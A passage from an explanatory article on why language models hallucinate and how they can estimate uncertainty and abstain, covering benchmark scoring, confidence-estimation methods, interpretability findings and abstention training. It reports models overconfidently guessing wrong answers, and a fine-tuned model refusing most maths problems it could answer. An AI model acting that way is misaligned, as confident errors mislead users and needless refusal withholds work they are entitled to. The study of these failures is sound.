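The theory does not cover everything. Models have often invented books and articles, and one-off facts can't easily explain those errors because authors publicize their work in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be bad at storing titles. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as whatever the source documents could contain. Under that odd definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes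 a statement absent from Wikipedia. The *Nature* paper separates truth from presence in the data, but its theorem on one-off facts still assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. That assumption fits birthdays well, but not the many facts that a model can infer from related ones.

The agent in the running example faces a similar problem, although the theorem isn't about an agent's past actions either. Its training data contains many sentences about why people skip files, but no record of why the agent skipped three files this afternoon.

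### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers have many methods for reducing false output after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of models work against these methods by giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This is the case L = 0, where the threshold is zero.

In the proof, abstaining always scores 0. If the test-taker has a finite list of possible answers and believes one of them is right, it must assign at least one of them a probability above zero. That answer has a positive expected score, so giving it beats abstaining, whatever else the test-taker believes.

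In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards, which are public rankings of models. Only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. On WildBench, "I don't know" could still score 3 or 4 out of 10, because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6. On SWE-bench, a programming test, a model fails whether it submits a wrong fix or admits that it couldn't find a fix.

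A September 2025 post on OpenAI's website by Kalai and colleagues illustrates the effect. It compares two of the company's models, the older o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One question asks in which years the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president.

| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
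| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, so even the more cautious model would have done slightly better by never answering.

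A second run of this comparison in the *Nature* paper, with somewhat different figures, shows why the accuracy ranking is misleading. Under ordinary conditions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini, the newer model, had scored lower under ordinary conditions because it guessed less often.

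### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old remedy, familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues propose also putting the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. For example, the rule could be that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Giving 75% credit for abstaining and none for a wrong answer would create the same incentives. A good model should then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and become more selective as the penalty grows.

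To see how this would affect developers, the researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested a simple safeguard in which each model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. When the open rubric set no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

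| Average score, without → with the safeguard | Ordinary accuracy, no rubric in the prompt | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered all four models' scores on ordinary accuracy, so a developer optimizing for that metric would leave it out. With open rubrics, it raised all four models' scores whether the penalty for an error was 0, 3 or 9.

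With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard scored below the zero it would have earned by always abstaining. So at a penalty of 3, fewer than three quarters of the answers each model gave were right. These results suggest that all four models were overconfident, but they are a poor guide to which is best, because the study used default settings and did not equalize costs.

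### Do models apply the rule when they are given it?

An open rubric works as intended only if a model compares the stated threshold with its own chance of being right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of four small open models. With the threshold at 0.75, all twelve scored below zero. Moon then added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", and average abstention rose from 20% to 91%.

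That apparent caution had little to do with the stakes. A higher threshold should raise abstention, but going from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is irrational if their confidence in the answer stayed the same. Even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, so that the models only had to compare two numbers, their decisions barely changed with the threshold.

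These were small models, and larger ones have sometimes done better, as the four in the *Nature* study did. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained at thresholds under 80% with the first prompt. The researchers then wrote 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a 100% threshold. With that wording, the model abstained more often as the threshold rose. A model may be able to follow the rule with one wording and appear to ignore it with another.

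In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, responded little to penalties ranging from 0.1 to 100. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence instead of letting the model decide.

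On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this improved all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten still scored below zero, because the right rule cannot make up for such inaccurate confidence figures. The models' expected calibration errors on these questions ranged from 0.47 to 0.85.

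Moon found a similar limit. Software that applied the threshold to a corrected confidence score did well at t = 0.5, answering 46% of the questions and getting 71% of those right. Moon derived the correction from questions of the same kind with known answers. When the correction came from one collection of trivia questions and was used on another, the system scored worse at t = 0.75 than it would have by always abstaining. Chow's rule has the same problem when it relies on estimated probabilities, and an agent that moves between unfamiliar tasks will run into it often.

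### Is grading the main cause?

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximizes a right-or-wrong score, but this does not establish that models guess because of such scores. In their post for OpenAI, they write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They argue that developers choose data, training methods and finished models by their benchmark results, and so tend to keep the ones that lead to good guessing. The SimpleQA case study fits this argument, since it measures whether the scores would reward a developer for adding a safeguard, but it does not test whether developers would respond. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its caution kept it from ranking first on accuracy, so leaderboard rank is not the only factor in which models get released.

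Yona and colleagues argue instead that models may not be able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough. If so, better incentives mostly move a model along its risk-coverage curve, reducing errors by making it answer fewer questions. On a revised version of SimpleQA, leading models either answered nearly everything and made many errors or abstained often and lost right answers too, and none came close to avoiding both problems.

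The two runs of GPT-5-mini in the *Nature* paper allow a rough check of both explanations. When told to guess, the model got 21.8% of the questions right and 76.7% wrong. Without that instruction, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, so abstaining removed about 73% of its errors and only 27% of its right answers. The model could usefully distinguish questions it was likely to get wrong, and an instruction to guess was enough to make it answer them anyway, which supports Kalai and colleagues. But 57% of the answers it still gave without the instruction were wrong, which supports Yona and colleagues. Incentives appear to explain much of the guessing when a model has almost no relevant information, and much less of the error when it has a plausible but mistaken answer.

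An example from Kalai and colleagues also supports this. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can easily answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Yona and colleagues would rather have models express doubt than withhold answers. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer that is properly hedged counts as a hypothesis for the user to consider. Hedging preserves correct answers that a strict confidence threshold would discard, and Kalai and colleagues agree that scoring should eventually allow for replies such as "I would guess". Hedging helps less when an agent has to act rather than answer.

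Another objection is commercial. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations, but argues that they would spoil the experience of using a chatbot. If so, developers would have a reason to favour guessing even if every leaderboard changed its scoring. The threshold need not be high, though, which partly answers the objection. With an open rubric, a user who wants a best guess can ask for one.

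However, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that most users never state a penalty. They suggest that tests without a stated rubric could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. The manager who asks about the three skipped files does not give a value for L, so the agent has to work out from the situation whether a wrong reason would be a minor slip or could lead the manager to delete the files.

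## How can a system tell that it is unsure of its own answer?

To apply the threshold rule, an agent must estimate p, the chance that its answer is right. Researchers commonly do this in one of five ways: they read the probabilities the model gave to its own words, ask the model whether its answer is true, ask it for a percentage chance that the answer is right, compare several answers to the same question, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. The methods differ in how much computation and access to the model they need, and in which errors they miss.

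### The probabilities of the answer's words

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that are often three or four characters long, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73. Using this probability as a signal of uncertainty takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the token probabilities anyway. But they aren't available for many commercial models, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out.

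The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. A one-token answer at 0.9 scores 0.9, but ten tokens at 0.9 score 0.35, although the model was just as sure of each token. The usual correction is an average per token (a geometric mean), which is 0.9 in both cases. However, an average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a ten-token answer contains a date, and the model gives the day a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99, the average is 0.88, which looks confident. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods on models that handle images as well as text, and found that the most uncertain token was a better guide than the average.

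Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer, but the probability is split among them, so each phrasing can score low even if the model would always answer Paris. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives this as a basic reason why methods designed for fixed lists of answers don't carry over to language models.

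Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because each answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). When the largest model was shown all the options, each labelled with a letter, the probabilities it gave them closely matched how often they were right.

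That result depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. This is a bad sign for abstention, which also requires a model to reject every available answer.

These models came straight from pretraining. Later training on people's preferences tends to concentrate a model's probability on a few responses. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of models trained this way looked badly miscalibrated. They largely fixed this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores z by a constant T before turning them into probabilities:

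pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. If two options have probabilities of 95% and 5%, the T of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used lowers the 95% to 76%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a best T of 4.1 for GPT-4o, which would lower the 95% to 67%.

Choosing T requires a set of questions with known answers, and the chosen value may not suit other kinds of question. Scaling also cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives 95% to a wrong answer on one two-option question and 90% to a right answer on another, the wrong answer will have the higher confidence at any value of T.

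### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also had models grade their own answers. After a model answered a question, they showed it the question and the proposed answer in a second prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability that the model gives to "(A)" is a confidence score called P(True). Because the reply is a single letter, differences in wording no longer matter. The method adds only one short query, but it still needs access to token probabilities.

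P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples, but reasonably calibrated with 20. Answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the difference was larger for larger models.

Showing the model some of its other attempts also helped it judge short answers, but helped less with long ones such as computer programs. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who the third US president was, and the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington. The model then has to judge whether the answer "James Monroe" is true.

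The weakness of P(True) is that the same model writes and grades the answer. The model usually rates its own answers as plausible, and whatever caused an error in the answer can also cause an error in the grade. Models of every size were better at sorting the answers of small models into right and wrong than those of larger models.

P(True) also concerns the world rather than the model. Kadavath and colleagues note that it estimates whether a statement is correct by accepted standards, and the model has no explicit way to tell whether it or somebody else wrote the statement. So a high P(True) for a good reason to skip files is not evidence that the agent skipped them for that reason.

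### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, adds only a few words to the answer and needs no access to the model's internals.

The confidence a model states is often useless. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 80.7% of the readable replies stated the maximum confidence, whether the answer was right or wrong. No usable figure appeared in 9.6% of replies, and larger models did not solve either problem. Stated confidence was only a little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.60, against 0.71 for P(True).

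Results for text-only models are better, but they depend on how the prompt asks for confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only a model's visible output, using four models that ranged from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-4B got 26% right on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When it reasoned first and then stated its confidence, its expected calibration error was 0.64, which implies an average confidence of around 90%.

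A different prompt reduced that error to 0.20 by telling the model to list several candidate answers, add "none of the above", and divide 100% among them. The model then couldn't give 99% to one answer without also rating the alternatives. Inferring confidence from phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" worked worse than asking for a number.

Wang and Zhang warn that a model's stated confidence may reflect a way of speaking learned in training rather than the model's actual uncertainty. People usually write "90% sure" as a figure of speech, and a model trained on their text can do the same.

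### Sampling the answer several times

If a model gives a different answer each time someone asks the same question, at least some of the answers must be wrong or incomplete. Repeated sampling uses this to estimate confidence. Simply counting identical answers doesn't work, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Nature* in 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford dealt with this problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method has three steps:

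1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgment.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread among them.

In the simple version, the probability pᵢ of each group is its share of the samples, and the formula is

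semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Entropy is measured in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. If all ten differ in meaning, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30. Before an agent can compare this score with a threshold such as 0.75, someone has to work out how often answers at each level of entropy are correct, because the score is not a probability of being right.

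The full version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers instead of by the number of answers. The simple version, which only counts answers, worked about as well and needs only the text of the model's answers.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and question set, using the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models of the time. It had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so they thought it might become more competitive.

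Grouping by meaning can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The software put these compatible answers in separate groups and marked the model as uncertain. A question with many right answers, such as "name a city in France", would also produce high entropy without any error.

High entropy can have more than one cause. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's limited knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. An agent can often reduce epistemic uncertainty by opening another file. Farquhar and colleagues' method does not separate the two, so an agent can't tell from the entropy score alone whether looking further would help.

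Long answers are harder to compare, because two good summaries may cover different topics. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers checked whether the new answers agreed with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were likely to be true. An agent could check its report on ten files the same way, but each claim would need several new queries.

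The main objection to sampling is the amount of computation it takes. Drawing ten samples means generating ten more answers, and grouping them can take a few dozen calls to the second model. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) therefore proposes estimating entropy from the highest probabilities among the sampled answers instead of comparing their meanings, which again requires access to token probabilities.

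Wang and Zhang's tests on newer models suggest that samples are more useful when each one comes with a stated confidence. The table gives averages over their four models and three sets of open-ended questions. Higher AUROC and lower calibration error are better.

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Confidence divided among candidates, asked once | 0.77 | 0.14 |
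| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.76 | 0.16 after rescaling |
| Stated confidence, combined over five samples | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Confidence divided among candidates, combined over five samples | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Semantic entropy used five samples here, half as many as in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Still, several related methods that also compared the meanings of five samples reached only about 0.78. Wang and Zhang found no method that performed best in every case. Combining samples could even worsen calibration on easy questions, because a single stray answer lowered the confidence of a model that was nearly always right. On one set of easy questions, GPT-5-mini's calibration error rose from 0.01 to 0.11.

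Methods that combined several signals did best overall on the open-ended questions. One of the strongest, DiNCo, measures the model's confidence in rival answers as well as its own. For example, the model might give 90% confidence to its answer, "1998", and 80% to a rival, "1999". They cannot both be right, so DiNCo divides 0.9 by the total of 1.7 to get 0.53. It then averages this with a score for how well the model's sampled answers agree.

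The ranking of methods also varies between studies. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a method related to semantic entropy gave the best results for 11 of the 12 models, with P(True) second. Anyone who relies on one of these signals should test it on their own model and task.

### When every sample is wrong

Semantic entropy depends only on how the answers divide into groups. In the example above, it is 0.80 whether the group of seven is right, the group of two is right, or all ten answers are wrong. It measures how consistent the model's answers are, and a model can give the same false answer consistently.

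Suppose a model has learned a common misconception so well that it gives the false answer 99% of the time. Ten samples will all give that answer in about 90% of cases (0.99¹⁰), so the entropy will be 0. Taking more samples doesn't help, because it only measures more accurately how often the model gives the false answer. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not catch errors a model learned from its training data, systematic mistakes in reasoning, or deliberate deception.

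Comparing a model's answer with a different model's answer may reveal errors that repeated sampling misses. Wang and Zhang describe work by Xue and colleagues, who made this comparison and found that even a weaker second model added useful information. It should help least with widespread misconceptions, since both models may have learned them from similar text.

Likewise, an agent that replies "they were duplicates" every time the manager asks about the skipped files has a semantic entropy of 0, whether or not that was the reason.

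### Training a probe

As a model processes a question, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from them, such as whether the model is about to answer incorrectly. A trained probe needs very little compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals, and training it usually requires many questions with known answers.

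Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate whether it can answer a question before it proposes an answer. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know". They then added a small output to the model to predict this label, and retrained the whole model along with it.

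The trained model worked well on new trivia questions, and its confidence on them was well calibrated. The table shows the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC on other tasks, after training on trivia alone and after training on all the listed tasks except school mathematics.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
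| Predicting a passage's last word | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia alone taught the model something that carried over to other tasks, especially arithmetic. But its confidence on new tasks was often far off, and usually too low. On last-word prediction, it gave low scores to almost everything. Training on more tasks raised its AUROC on the school problems, but it was then overconfident about them. This is a serious weakness for agents, because many of their tasks were not in any training set.

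A simpler probe had similar problems. Farquhar and colleagues trained a basic classifier on the model's final activations, without retraining the model. Its average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions. Semantic entropy, which needs no training examples, performed better.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* describes the semantic entropy probe, which is trained to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations. Once trained, the probe doesn't need repeated sampling. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would give a low uncertainty score to an error the model makes consistently.

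P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to a trivia question or a correct hint for a mathematics problem. An agent needs this behaviour because its confidence about a file's contents should rise once it has opened the file.

It is less clear what P(IK) measures, because a classifier might learn which questions are hard for everyone instead of which ones this model can answer. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

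A probe for explanations would be much harder to train, because it would require many cases in which the true cause of the agent's behaviour is known, and the transcript often doesn't contain that cause.

### Do models use their confidence when they abstain?

All five methods let an outsider estimate a model's confidence, but they don't show whether the model itself uses anything similar to decide whether to answer. It might instead abstain on questions that merely sound difficult. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They ran a four-phase experiment on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each rewritten with four options.

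In the first phase, models had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. Separately, they showed each model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "no chance" to "almost certain". They took both measurements before mentioning abstaining, so the option to abstain could not have affected them.

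The second phase added a fifth option, which was to abstain. GPT-4o's results were as follows.

| GPT-4o, 1,000 questions | Had to answer | Could abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 637 | 300 |
| Wrong | 363 | 134 |
| Abstained | – | 566 |

GPT-4o abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low in the first phase. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to its choices and found that it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The shift was gradual, with a ten-point rise in confidence lowering the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points. The fitted value for Gemma 3 27B was about 38%, so models given the same instructions can apply very different thresholds.

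Confidence affected abstention roughly ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its type, or the amount of relevant material a Wikipedia search returned. Even so, most of GPT-4o's behaviour remained unexplained. The curve based on confidence had a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 means that confidence doesn't help predict abstention and 1 means that it predicts abstention perfectly.

Relying on confidence also did not make GPT-4o good at choosing when to abstain. The totals in the table imply that abstaining removed 63% of its errors but also 53% of its right answers. Abstaining on 566 questions at random would have removed about 57% of each. GPT-4o gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, so under the scoring used earlier, the option to abstain improved its score only if a wrong answer lost more than about 1.5 points.

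### Changing a model's confidence from the inside

In the third phase, the researchers tested whether confidence causes changes in abstention or is only correlated with it. They did this by changing the activations of Gemma 3 27B directly, a technique called activation steering. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gave them a direction that represented confidence. They then added or subtracted this direction while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

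Steering Gemma's confidence changed how often it answered far more than how accurately it answered. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence push to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence push.

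Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving probability from the abstention option to the real answers. Another 26% came from changing how often Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but it doesn't by itself show that this something is confidence. The researchers chose their two groups by the gap between Gemma's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. The direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to abstain, which would help explain why adding it changes how often the model abstains. The 67% estimate has a related problem because it uses the probability of the abstention option to explain whether the model chose that option, and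 the two are nearly the same.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told each model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Unlike the small models that Moon tested, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it would skip. But it followed the instruction loosely and was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but according to the fitted curve, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Each ten-point rise in the threshold improved the accuracy of its answers by only about one percentage point.

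The confidence levels that models picked in words were worse than the scaled probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, the verbal levels helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

To find out where the two measures came from, the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations from just before it answered. The probes could partly predict both measures, and given the activations, neither measure helped predict the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure is an incomplete reading of a richer internal signal. That signal still predicted poorly whether Gemma's answers were correct. A probe trained to predict correctness had an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 for Gemma's scaled probabilities.

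The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase. The finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore covers only the four models that abstained more often. Llama may have had a usable confidence signal and not used it, or it may have had no such signal. The experiment can't distinguish these cases.

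The prompt in the second phase was also misleading. It included the warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and the instruction to abstain if no option was clearly correct, but every question had a correct option. A model might have abstained because it was unsure or because it concluded that all four options were wrong. Kadavath and colleagues' results with "none of the above" suggest that models can be bad at judging whether every option is wrong, even when their ordinary probabilities are well calibrated.

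Finally, the models had to pick an answer from a short list immediately, without reasoning in writing first. An agent's uncertainty can build up over dozens of steps, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism works in that case.

### When a familiar name suppresses "I can't answer"

Other research looks for the mechanism itself. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) used a technique that breaks a model's activations into simpler parts, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. Some parts became active when a model read the name of someone it could recall facts about, such as a known athlete, and others when it read an unfamiliar name. Changing these parts could make a model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it didn't.

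Anthropic found a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes the work for general readers, and a detailed paper appeared on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers identified features, patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, and traced how they strengthen or suppress one another.

One group of features, active by default whenever a user asks the model something, pushes it to say that it can't answer. Other features, which respond to familiar people and subjects, suppress this group. If someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the suppressing features and the model answers basketball. "Michael Batkin" is an unfamiliar name, so the first group stays active and the model declines to answer.

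The researchers then activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model quite consistently said that he plays chess. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, the model's replies sometimes suggested uncertainty.

The mechanism can fail without any intervention when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name. They suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model produced a plausible guess. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined,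 without any intervention, when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

This is one explanation for why a model can give a false answer without a warning. The guess about Karpathy was sensible, but the process that should have flagged it as a guess responded to the model's familiarity with him. An agent could make a similar mistake with a well-known software library, treating familiarity with the library's name as knowledge of what a particular function does.

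The evidence comes from a few prompts and one model, and not every intervention worked. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Other interventions required changes much larger than normal activity. Anthropic's researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The features also respond to things other than knowledge. In an August 2025 follow-up on the Transformer Circuits Thread, telling the model to play a child made an "I don't know" feature more active, even though the model could normally answer the question.

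## Can a model be trained to abstain at the right times?

A model can have a signal of its own uncertainty and still abstain at the wrong times, as GPT-4o did when it withheld more right answers than wrong ones. Developers have tried to improve this by training models on examples of suitable replies, and by having models generate replies and rewarding the better ones.

### Learning from labelled examples

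Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It usually pairs every question with its correct answer, whether or not the model already knew it. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) argued that this teaches models to guess, and proposed first sorting the questions by whether the model already knows the answer.

One method runs the model once on each training question, then creates a training example containing the correct answer. The example ends with "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. After training, the model answers a new question and then rates its answer in the same words.

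Tests of the method used early LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and a score that rises when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the largest model scored 68.9 out of 100 with the method and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. On subjects left out of training, the scores were 77.4 and 67.4. But on unfamiliar topics in another question set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, below the 78.1 it reached with ordinary fine-tuning.

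The labels in this method become outdated because they describe the model as it was before training. Each training step changes the model, and the examples supply answers it didn't know, so it may be trained to say "I am unsure" about questions it can now answer. Testing each question only once is also crude, since a question the model gets right half the time is labelled either known or unknown.

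*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter label. It sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown only if all 256 were wrong. When these labels were added to a reward that already worked well, the model's average score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell from 25.6 to 23.2. The paper attributes this to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

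They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, using a variant of R-Tuning that replaces the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the resulting model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before the training. It seems to have learned to abstain on unfamiliar kinds of question, including ones it could easily have answered.

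### A reward with three values

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Because the current model writes the replies, the scores reflect what it can answer correctly at that point in training. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The checker needs a correct answer to compare with. A transcript can provide one for questions about what an agent did, but rarely for questions about why. Training a probe has the same limitation.

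TruthRL uses a common algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of replies to the same question and compares each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a reply more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a model replies to a question eight times, with two right answers, three abstentions and three wrong answers. The rewards add up to −1, with a mean of −0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.78. The table compares the result with a simpler reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

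| Reply | Advantage, three-way reward | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right (2 of 8) | 1.44 | 1.73 |
| Abstains (3 of 8) | 0.16 | −0.58 |
| Wrong (3 of 8) | −1.12 | −0.58 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages abstaining and errors equally. The three-way reward slightly encourages abstaining here because only two of the five attempted answers (40%) were right, which is below the 50% threshold set by a penalty of 1. With three right and two wrong, the advantage of abstaining would be −0.16. The same reward therefore pushes the model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer those it usually gets right, without any labels prepared in advance.

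Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are Llama's results on CRAG when the prompt included retrieved documents:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
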